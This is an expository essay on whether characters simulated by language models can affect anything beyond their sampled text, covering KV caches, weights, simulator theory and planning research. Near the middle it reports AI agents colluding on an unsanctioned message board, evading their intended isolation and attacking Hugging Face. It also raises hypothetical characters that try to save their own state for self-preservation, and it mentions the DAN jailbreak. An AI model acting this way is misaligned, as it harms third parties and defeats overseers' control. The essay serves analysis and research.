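# Whether simulated characters in a language model are confined to the sampled text or reach further through shared weights

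## How a language model produces a character

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. A program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to write text of any length. Developers train these models on enormous collections of human writing, in which people speak, argue, scheme and change their minds. A model that continues such writing well will produce person-like patterns, such as a politician giving a speech or two colleagues in a short story. Researchers call these patterns characters, or simulacra. Some behave like agents, in that what they say and do in the text serves a goal. The assistant in a chat product may itself be a character of this kind.

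Whether a character can affect anything beyond its own lines depends on where in the system it resides, so this section follows one line of dialogue from start to finish. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) contains a suitable scene, partly written by a version of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same post for months. To protect his own ambitions, he gives her a lukewarm reference. Suppose the story continues with Linda telephoning David to ask how the reference went, and the text breaks off after the words "David said" and an opening quotation mark. The model now has to supply David's reply.

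### From the story so far to David's next word

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, emojis and so on (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). The context is the set of tokens, in order, that the model conditions on. The model computes the conditional probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is how likely each candidate for the next token is, given the n tokens so far. Here the context runs from the first word about Linda to the quotation mark, and wₙ₊₁ is the first token that David speaks.

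One run of the network over a text is a forward pass. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The usual way to describe what happens there goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If h stands for the vector at one position, layer ℓ does this:

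h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

At each position, the feed-forward update uses only that position's vector, while the attention update brings in information from other positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model in which the vector is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers.

In the attention step of every layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the model compares its query with the key at each position up to and including its own. The weight on position j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the key. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, so positions whose keys match the query better contribute more. Because no position can draw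 on later ones, only the last position has access to the whole context. In the scene, that position is the quotation mark before David's reply.

The software that runs a language model stores each token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. These stored numbers are called the cached activations, or KV cache. *DropKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the cache, divides text generation into two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass and saves the keys and values. In the second, decoding, the model processes one new token at a time. The new token's query attends to the saved keys and values, and the model adds the token's own key and value to the cache.

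*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the size of the cache per token as 2 × L × n × d numbers, where L is the number of layers, n is the number of sets of keys and values per layer, and d is the length of each key or value. For example, a model with 32 layers, 8 sets per layer and a length of 128 stores 65,536 numbers for every token. The same paper argues that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream, since each key and value is a fixed function of the residual vector at its layer. If the software deleted the cache, it could rebuild it by running the same weights over the same text.

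After the final layer the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

p(next token | context) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here LN rescales the vector h, the matrix W converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Suppose "Honestly" gets 0.3, "It" gets 0.2, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The sampling program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the context, and discards the other candidates. The model then processes the new token, attends to the cache, and produces the next set of probabilities.

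A single sampled token can change what David says next. "Honestly" may lead to a confession and "It" to a smooth evasion, and the chosen token becomes part of the evidence about David's character. His line ends when the model samples a closing quotation mark. If Linda speaks next, the same weights and sampling program produce her words using the same cache, with no separate step for changing characters.

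### The rule and the things that evolve under it

The writer janus proposed in 2022 that a language model is best seen as a simulator, and Shanahan and colleagues took up the idea. The simulator is the trained model together with the procedure that samples text from it. Shanahan and colleagues also include the user interface. Characters are among the things the simulator produces when it runs.

In janus's comparison, a trained model is like the laws of physics, and a character is like a person. The laws hold everywhere and at all times, while a person evolves under them and has wants that the laws do not have. We attribute a failed algebra exam to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, one model can write both Linda, who wants a job, and David, who wants to keep her from getting it, and the model need not have either aim. If the next chapter follows Linda to another city, David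 may drop out of the story while the same model continues to write it.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because a physical system starts in a definite state, while a few sentences about David leave most of his character open. He may be ashamed of himself or pleased. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the model as maintaining a distribution over characters that fit the text so far, which narrows as the text continues. They compare the model to an improvising performer who has no fixed part, and they take no position on whether anything inside the network explicitly represents a character.

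A persona is the set of traits, beliefs and preferences that the model attributes to a character, as distinct from the character's words. David's persona includes ambition, some skill at hiding it, and the belief that Linda suspects nothing.

### Where the Assistant comes from

A model gains its ability to write David during pre-training. The developer runs the network over a large collection of documents and, at each position, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers the network uses in all its computations, to reduce the prediction error. The standard measure of that error is −log P(actual next token), averaged over the documents. The result is called a base model, and a base model helped write the scene above.

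A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Marks and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication, or a chess game without some grasp of the rules. On their account, a model continuing the scene with Linda and David has to represent what each character believes and wants, and something about the story's implied author.

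A base model can already serve as a rough chat partner. The developer formats the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", inserts the user's question, and samples the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations before the real one, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. In post-training, developers use dialogues of this form to adjust the weights again, reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones.

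Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly refines a persona the model could already represent, and that users of a chat product interact mainly with that persona. They call this account the persona selection model and are unsure how complete it is. Their terminology is useful even if the account is partly wrong. The Assistant is the character whose turns a chat model learns to write, and it is a different kind of thing from the network that writes them. The network can also continue the user's turn, but chat products normally stop it first.

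Characters can also nest. If a user asks a chat model for the story of Linda and David, David's reply appears inside the Assistant's turn. The token "Honestly" in his reply is both David's word and part of the Assistant's answer to the user.

### Four places where something about David could reside

Given the steps above, four places could hold information about a character. They differ mainly in how long they last and what can use them afterwards.

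| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | What can read it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | The tokens of the story (and, in the same context, whatever a person typed) | As long as someone keeps the text | Any forward pass with that text in its context; people and other programs |
| Residual stream | The running vector at each position | One forward pass | Later layers at the same position; later positions only by way of keys and values |
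| Cached activations | A set of keys and values for each token at every layer | Usually while the conversation is active, and longer if the provider stores them | Later positions in the same context; other requests that begin with identical text |
| Weights | The numbers that training has set | Until the developer trains the model again | Every forward pass, on any text |

The entry on identical text reflects commercial practice. OpenAI says in its guide to prompt caching that it saves keys and values so that a later request with the same beginning doesn't have to recompute them. For models from GPT-5.6 onwards, customers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. The later request can use the saved state only up to the first point where its content differs. A second conversation could therefore reuse the cached activations behind David's scene only if it opened with the same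 scene.

When David is about to speak, the text contains Linda's request, his pursuit of the same post, the lukewarm reference and the telephone call, but none of his reply. The residual stream at the quotation mark holds whatever the model has computed for choosing the first token, which may include more than a word. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a representation of something like unease or guilt might be active at that point without appearing in the text.

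The cached activations hold what the model computed while processing the earlier sentences. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a simple case in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believed a container held. They then copied residual vectors from a run on one story into a run on a second. When they replaced the vector at the final token after layer 56, the model gave the first story's answer in all 80 cases. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model gave the wrong drink from the second story. The vector at that stage evidently held a pointer to a place in the story, and the model had not yet retrieved the drink.

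If David's scene works in the same way, the model stores a record that ties him to the post at the positions of the earlier words about his ambition, and retrieves it through attention at the quotation mark. This is an extrapolation, because Prakash and colleagues used templated stories and analyzed only those that the model answered correctly. A motive that runs through a whole scene also may not be stored as neatly in a few tokens as the contents of a cup.

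When the model writes David's answer, it draws on what its weights retain from training about rivals, references and awkward conversations. The weights contain nothing specific to this telephone call, and writing the scene does not change them. They would change because of David only if a developer later used the text for training.

One argument from simulator theory is that a character like David exists only while the simulator is producing his words, and so can affect little beyond them. The opposing view is that, because he runs on weights and activations the model also uses for other text, the machinery behind a scheming colleague could shape predictions on prompts where David never appears. A separate question is whether such an influence would only make his traits turn up in someone else's text, or could ever happen because it serves David's goal.

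## The argument that characters are confined to the sampled text

Janus calls the agents in a model's text ephemeral because a change of scene can remove them and bring in others. One could conclude that a character can do little, however cunning it seems, because it doesn't exist between its lines and can act only through words.

Several writers supply parts of this argument. None of them assembles the parts and draws the conclusion, so the following version is a reconstruction:

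1. A character exists only while the model is generating its text.
2. It acts only through the tokens that the sampling program draws for it.
3. The weights do not change while it runs, and separate conversations normally share nothing else.
4. A character therefore has little reach beyond its own text.

### Who holds which part

The claim about existence has the most backing. Shanahan and colleagues write that simulacra "only come into being when the simulator is run" and depend entirely on the simulator. In a note on the term, janus described simulacra as physically strings of text, and added that a simulated person terminates if he is absent from the next scene, even though the text continues.

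Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chat model to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time, so the model had evidently not chosen one. A model could record its choice in a hidden monologue, or in coded form in the visible conversation, but that record would also be text.

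The strongest wording comes from *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI welfare*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post compares three candidates for what in a language model might have a life that can go well or badly for it: each conversation, the base model as a whole, and each simulacrum. If simulacra are the right candidate, the post says, a simulacrum that the sampler has not drawn is "nonexistent", and one that it has drawn lasts only as long as the processing that produces it. The post does not endorse any of the three views.

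The post explains the view about simulacra with an analogy adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. A patient is talking to a doctor, who says one sentence and leaves the room. Another doctor comes in, reads the notes, says the next sentence and leaves too. Each doctor stands for a simulacrum, and the notes stand for the conversation so far. The post is inconsistent about how long a simulacrum lasts, describing it in some places as a single processing event and in others as a whole turn in the conversation. If it lasts for one forward pass, the David who says "Honestly" no longer exists when the next word is generated.

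Birch is arguing against the feeling that the same companion is present throughout a chat. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote him as calling this an illusion, because every step is a separate processing event. One step may run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street hold instead that a character arises in the exchange between the user and the model, and so can persist while different machines produce its lines. The dispute is about whether a character lasts through a conversation, and neither side claims that it continues outside one.

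A character acts only through its tokens because of the way a model produces text. According to *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a later summary of simulator theory, characters determine the text that the user sees. A character such as David has no other output. He cannot raise the probability of a convenient token once the network has computed it, or make the sampling program draw again.

The fixed weights correspond to the unchanging laws in janus's comparison. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer froze the weights before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, the model answers France, the 2018 winner. If a user corrects it, it might answer Argentina for the rest of that conversation, but it would answer France again in the next one.

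Remarks by janus and by Shanahan and colleagues count against the conclusion that characters have little reach. janus held that a model can do meaningful work, good or bad, mainly through simulacra, and added in a footnote that a character who knew what was happening might want to control the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues end their paper by warning readers not to take too much comfort from the idea that a chat model is only playing a role.

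### What frozen weights guarantee

The argument is at its strongest when it leaves aside the question of what a character is and looks only at what the output depends on. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on the formal meaning of simulation in language models, defines a model as a probability distribution together with a sampling function. Each new token is

wᵢ = Sample(P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), rᵢ)

where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that the program draws afresh at every step. The token depends on the earlier tokens, the random number and the model, and on nothing else.

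Now take two separate conversations. In one, the prompt x₁ is the story of Linda and David, and the model writes David's reply. In the other, a company gives the same model a prompt x₂, which asks whether to interview a certain applicant. If θ stands for the weights and y for the answer to the company, the probability of that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x₂) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x₂, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁; θ)

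The right-hand side contains neither x₁ nor anything David says. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the first word of the answer. That probability is the same whether the model has never written David, is writing him at that moment on another machine, or has written him a million times.

This result does not depend on the character's motives or abilities. Even a brilliant schemer could not reach x₂, because there is no channel to it. Most arguments for the safety of an AI system do rest on some claim about its motives or abilities. The argument here also requires no knowledge of what goes on inside the network.

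The separation can work against a character, as in an example from Shanahan and colleagues. A user prompts a base model to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. One person can play both buyers in separate conversations, compare the answers and expose the lies. The dealer in one conversation cannot find out what the dealer in the other has said, or even that the other conversation exists.

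Companies reuse stored keys and values between requests, but these are computed from opening words that the later request also contains. Apart from rounding, the probabilities are the same as if the company had run the network on those words again, so this reuse is not an exception.

The guarantee holds only if the weights are the same in both cases and nothing that David wrote or caused has entered x₂. Neither condition is a fact about David. janus noted that there is usually no continuity between calls to a model because of how people choose to use it, and people can choose otherwise.

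The guarantee is also limited to the effect of *running* David. It leaves open the effect of having weights that can produce him. A pocket calculator with a faulty carrying circuit has a similar problem. One sum doesn't affect the next, because the calculator keeps nothing between them, but the same fault can make both answers wrong.

Suppose the network uses a circuit c to work out what David would hide from Linda. A researcher could disable c and ask the model the company's question again. If the probability of "Yes" moved from 0.7 to 0.6, that would show that a circuit used to write David also affects the model's judgment of the applicant. The equation allows this, because c is part of θ. It only guarantees that c contributes the same amount to the company's answer whether or not David's scene was ever written.

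Comparing a model to the laws of physics makes this possibility easy to miss. A student's knowledge of algebra is in the student, not in the laws of physics. But most of what David knows about rivals and references is in the language model's weights, which correspond to the laws in this comparison. janus warned that the point about the student doesn't carry over simply to language models, because laws and the things that obey them have different roles in the two cases.

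The guarantee also lapses if a developer later trains the model on David's scene.

### The same computation without any sampling

One problem with the claim about existence is that it treats sampled text as special, although the network processes identical typed text the same way. Suppose the model samples David's reply, "Honestly, I could have been warmer", one token at a time. In another session, a person types the same story and reply, then asks the model to check the punctuation. The vector at each position depends only on the weights and the tokens up to that position, so the network computes the same vectors throughout David's reply in both sessions, apart from tiny rounding differences. A researcher could not tell from those vectors alone which reply was sampled.

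In a reply to *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI welfare*, a commenter objects to confining simulacra to the sampled text. The commenter finds it sensible to say that a simulacrum exists to the extent that the model carries out computations relevant to making decisions on the simulacrum's behalf, regardless of which token is then sampled. If sampling were necessary, the commenter argues, it would follow, oddly, that no simulacra exist during training or during prefill, when the model processes a prompt, even though the model can perform all the same computations then.

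To predict the lines of a man like David in a training document, the network may need to work out what he wants and what he is hiding. But it samples no tokens, because the document already contains his words.

According to the reply, a single forward pass might then contain vast numbers of simulacra. The network computes the probabilities of both "Honestly" and "It" before the sampling program chooses between them, so it has done the computation behind both a David who confesses and a David who evades. Only measurement can determine whether it does separate computation for each possible David or makes one general estimate of how people in his position talk.

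A defender of the original wording can appeal to the definition used by Shanahan and colleagues, who count the sampling procedure as part of the simulator. A model that only reads a story is then not running the simulator, so no character comes into being. This settles how to use a word, but the model computes the same vectors whichever definition we choose. A more substantial defence is that a computation becomes an action only when it produces a token, so a character the model merely reads about does nothing. But in the session about punctuation, the model computes keys and values at the positions of David's words and attends to them when it writes its advice. In training, the error on his lines contributes to the next weight update. In both cases the computation can have effects even though the sampler produced none of his words.

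The argument still works if "sampling" is replaced with "running the network". The equation for the company's answer holds whether the model wrote David's scene or only read it. But with this change, a character is present whenever the model processes a text about him, including text it didn't write. It also becomes harder to say when he is absent. The computations relevant to David's decisions could include general ones about ambition or concealment, which the network may also perform for a text in which he never appears.

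A commenter who discussed the term with janus went further and denied that a character belongs to any one text. In that discussion, a "trajectory" meant a particular text as it unfolds, one of the many a model could write. The commenter held that a simulacrum is expressed across all the trajectories it acts through, and that many simulacra act through each trajectory at once. The commenter compared a simulacrum to a phased array, an antenna made up of many small transmitters. No single scene contains the whole of David, just as no single transmitter is an instance of the array. On this view, one should be able to ask of any simulacrum which tokens, in which texts, it influences.

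janus called this view coherent and very Platonic, and replied that people switch between the two ways of talking as it suits them. The example was DAN, a character that users invoke with various prompts to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. People call a particular appearance "DAN", and they also use the name for the whole phenomenon. A different commenter, who preferred to treat the text as the state of the simulation, conceded that simulacra don't exist purely in the text even so, because talk of them brings in features that have to be inferred from it.

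Whether David reaches beyond the sampled text depends largely on what "David" means. If the name means one appearance, the independence result applies in full, and no appearance affects another in a separate context. If it means the whole pattern, David reaches thousands of conversations, but nothing passes between them. The appearances resemble one another because the same weights produce them, just as two copies of a novel match without being in contact. The commenter also claimed that changing a single instance changes them all. That fairly describes what can happen when a developer retrains the model, but it is wrong about changes to the prompt, since a user who gives David a change of heart in one story doesn't change him in any other.

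### How far text can carry a character's influence

Even if a character can act only through its tokens, it may still have a wide reach, because text can have many effects. Shanahan and colleagues made this point in 2023, when developers had begun to connect chat models to calculators, calendars and websites. If a model can send email, post on social media or use a bank account, the actions of a character it plays have real consequences. They observe that someone tricked by the character into sending money to a real account would find little consolation in learning that the model was only playing a role.

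The network only produces probabilities for the next token, and the sampling program only draws tokens from them. Software around the model checks the output for text in an agreed format, such as an instruction to email a given message to a given address. When the software finds such an instruction, it sends the email and adds the result to the context.

Memory files work in a similar way across time. Some systems let a model save notes during one session and then insert them into the context of a later one. This breaks one of the two conditions behind the independence result. The equation for p(y | x₂) remains true, but x₂ now includes text from the earlier session. If a character in that session had written a lukewarm reference that ended up in the company's prompt, the probability of "Yes" might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, whether or not the character still existed in any sense.

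The analogy of the doctors illustrates the same point, although the post uses it for another purpose. Each doctor leaves after one sentence, but the notes stay in the room, so a doctor who writes down the wrong allergy can harm the patient an hour later. The argument for little reach conflates how long a thing lasts with how long its effects last.

Some characters might even try to produce effects of this kind. Shanahan and colleagues consider a chat model whose user has convinced it that it is under threat, and ask what a character with a survival instinct would try to preserve. It might be the hardware, the processes serving all current users, or only the present conversation. The character might also try to save the state of that conversation so that a new instance could restore it later, which would require only text and somewhere to keep it. The paper presents these as possibilities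 and reports no cases of them.

Other instances of a model can also read what one instance writes. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that they had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 eventually took part in the attack.

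The messages seem to have changed what individual agents did. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents delegating work to one another and, in their own terms, "sacrificing" themselves for the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It then tried to delay, but the others apparently convinced it to run an experiment that would end in its own failure.

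An exchange of text is enough to explain such behaviour, without any change to the weights or any link between different agents' activations. Each agent may have met every premise of the confinement argument by acting only through its tokens and leaving the weights unchanged. Even so, the software meant to isolate the agents failed, and together they attacked another company.

The case calls for caution because the investigators had only six days on site and too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the hacks, to search it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. It is also unclear how well the vocabulary of simulators fits these agents, since Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models and allowed that the distinction between simulator and simulacra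 might start to break down after fine-tuning. The board connected either 1,200 characters or one character 1,200 times over, depending on which of the two usages one adopts. These doubts do not affect the basic point that text from one context altered behaviour in others.

The confinement argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its original one. While the weights stay fixed, running a character can affect a separate context only if something the character wrote, or something its words caused, enters that context. How much influence the character has this way depends on the tools, files and readers people give it.

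### Three claims about reach without text

The harder cases are prompts that contain nothing a character wrote or caused. The claim that characters reach such prompts through the shared weights may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

They may mean that a character's machinery is active elsewhere. In the example, this would mean that the circuit that works out what David would hide also runs when the model reads the company's question. Researchers can test this by finding the circuit and recording its activity on other text, though the circuit could be active without affecting the answer. It may also be a mistake to call the circuit David's. A critic of janus's essay argued that much of what a model does to predict text is straightforward problem-solving rather than simulation of the writer. For example, the network may use the same arithmetic to add up David's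 salary as it does for an invoice, which would not mean that David was present in the invoice.

A stronger claim is that a character's traits spill over, shifting the model's predictions for someone else's text toward that character. For example, the model might produce a faintly grudging reference when asked to write one from an honest and generous manager. To attribute this to David's machinery, a researcher would have to show that the grudging tone goes away when the model lacks that machinery. There is often a simpler explanation as well. The prompt may contain a hint that the manager is holding back, in which case the model is only using its context correctly.

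The strongest claim is that a character exerts goal-directed influence, meaning that predictions change because the change serves its goal. A grudging reference isn't enough to establish this, even if David's machinery produced it. If the tone is only a trait that has leaked, the model will write grudgingly about every applicant. If it serves David's ambition, the reference should be cool when the applicant is his rival, warm when the applicant is David himself, and different again if a researcher gives him another ambition. Agents that write to one another can already influence each other in pursuit of an aim, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But to influence the answer to a prompt that none of its words have reached, a character would need machinery that detects how the prompt bears on its goal and shifts the answer accordingly. David cannot build this machinery while his scene is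 running, because the weights are fixed. Training would have had to create it beforehand and leave it in place while correcting the model's errors on every other kind of text.

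## What passes from one token to the next inside a conversation

After the character David says "Honestly", the model generates his next word using that token and the keys and values it has stored for all earlier tokens. Within one conversation, a character can therefore affect later text both through its words and through the computation behind them. The argument that characters are confined to the sampled text omits this computation, which doesn't appear in the transcript.

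### How much the cache holds

The example model with 32 layers stores 65,536 numbers for every token. At 16 bits each, they take up 1,048,576 bits, or 128 KiB. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can convey at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17, so the model stores roughly 62,000 times as much for each token as the token itself can convey. After 1,000 tokens, the cache takes up 125 MiB, while the choice of tokens fits into about 2 kilobytes.

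Tokens rarely carry close to 17 bits, because the context makes most of them partly predictable. The usual measure of the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the model's probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is near zero when one token is almost certain. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured it for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and found a median of 1.74 nats (about 2.5 bits) on ordinary web text and 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) on the model's own replies. At a typical point in its own reply, the model therefore assigns nearly all the probability to one token before sampling.

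### Computation without new information

These sizes say little about how much information the cache adds, since the software can rebuild it from the text. If K and V stand for the whole cache and θ for the weights, then

H(K, V | w₁ … wₙ, θ) = 0

Someone who has the tokens and the weights can learn nothing more from the cache. Similarly, the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97, add no information to the number, but finding them takes work, and someone who has written them down can use them at once.

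*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports a direct test on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. The researchers generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs were identical. They also built a system that stores one residual vector per token and recomputes keys and values when needed. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, this cut storage from 136 KB to 5 KB per token.

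On real hardware, the equation holds only up to rounding. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP16), 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. As a result, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. A model adds the same numbers in different orders depending on whether it uses a cache. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods in three open models on mathematics problems, generating up to 128 tokens. The texts differed at some point in every case, even when the program always took the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, the differences in tokens disappeared. The proof in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* assumes the same order of operations both times, which is not the case here. The cache therefore also depends on the order of the arithmetic, but the same software on the same machine reproduces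 the same rounding errors, and nothing suggests that these errors encode anything about the conversation.

Recomputability supports the confinement argument. It means David has no private memory that could survive the loss of the text, and that anyone with the transcript and the weights can reconstruct and inspect every activation that produced his words.

A defender of the opposing view can accept all of this. Most readers have only the transcript, and a stored result can affect later words even if someone could recompute it. If the cache holds David's decision to blame Linda's former manager, that decision could shape several sentences before any of them mentions the manager. The remaining disagreement is about whether models store and use such results.

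The architecture limits how much simulated characters could do with the activations carried over from earlier tokens. Later positions can use a result computed in layer 20 only from layer 21 upwards. However long the conversation, a chain of computation that isn't written into the text can't have more steps than the model has layers, which is 32 in the example. To continue the chain beyond that, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text, so that the next forward pass can use it from the first layer.

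### Why training fills the cache with useful things

A model can learn to prepare for later predictions, even though each is scored separately, because the prediction at one position uses keys and values from earlier positions. When training reduces the error on David's reply, it also adjusts the computation the model does while reading about his ambition.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made this precise. Suppose for the sake of the derivation that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the error at position j. The total gradient, which tells training how to change the weights, is then

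Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i reward computation at position i that helps a later prediction.

Computation at one token can help with later tokens in two ways. In what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, the model computes something for use at later tokens, though it doesn't help with the present one. Under their breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and this happens to help later as well. For example, representing David's ambition at the word "lukewarm" may improve the model's guess at the next word and also help with his evasions on the telephone, which would make it a breadcrumb. Working out his telephone excuse at that point would be pre-caching if it didn't help with the next word.

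To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, leaving out the terms with j > i. They first used an artificial task in which the right answer was occasionally a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs. An ordinary two-layer model learned to compute each sine in advance, even when each position had only a 1% chance of requiring the sum. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

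The results were different for natural language. A small model with the architecture of GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version with no access to the content of earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept nearly all the benefit of using earlier positions, which favours breadcrumbs. But the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a series of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest.

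Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that, in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contribute less to predicting the next few tokens than features that serve the present one. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but its simple linear predictor looked at most five tokens ahead and could miss anything stored for use much later. The task also matters, since in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held a good deal about tokens further on.

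The distinction between breadcrumbs and pre-caching matters less than one might expect for a character such as David, because a breadcrumb about his ambition can shape his later lines as much as a pre-cached excuse can. Even a strictly myopic model could therefore continue his scheme. In both cases, training rewards accurate prediction of the text, regardless of what David wants.

### Planning a rhyme

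Rhyming verse makes planning easier to test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. A model counts as planning only if it represents the future word at an earlier position and that representation influences the words in between.

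In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "starving rabbit". The researchers used a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network to find features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a second line that led to "habit" instead.

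They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention worked only at the line break. The word "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the text, so the model had to carry it forward through the keys and values stored at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

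Other models seem to do this less. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the coming rhyme word from the residual vector at the line break. This worked in the largest model of each family. As a control, they used probes to predict tokens eight places ahead in ordinary text, but these did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

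A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Ma and Rui also replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme at the best layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although the probe had found the rhyme at the same position. Those two models changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui altered the vector at the last word of the first line, so they were getting the rhyme from that word. The estimates come from five pairs of poems, with 20 samples per pair at each layer.

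*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models. Researchers could change the models' rhymes and answers to questions by steering their activations. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, under which the same representation must cause both the planned word and the wording that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, as when a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". When writing couplets, they often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

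Unstated information about upcoming text therefore does pass through the cache, at least in some large models. But a rhyme is much simpler than a motive, and the rhyme scheme and line break indicate when a model needs to prepare it, while nothing in David's telephone call indicates when he would need to prepare a lie.

### Whether a model treats a word as its own

Another experiment tested what the Assistant says about words already in the conversation. Developers can write the start of the Assistant's reply and let the model continue. They call this a prefill. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". They then asked whether the Assistant had meant to say that word. The Assistant usually answered, correctly,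 that it had not.

Next, they kept the text the same and changed the model's activations. To get a vector for "bread", they recorded the activations when someone asked the model to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. They added this vector to the residual stream at the positions of the sentence before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to disown "bread", and in one example it made up a reason for having thought of it.

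The researchers tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with trials in which they injected nothing or an unrelated word. Adding the matching vector only at the later question did not have a similar effect. This timing suggests that the model compares the word with what it had computed before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and weaker in many other Claude models.

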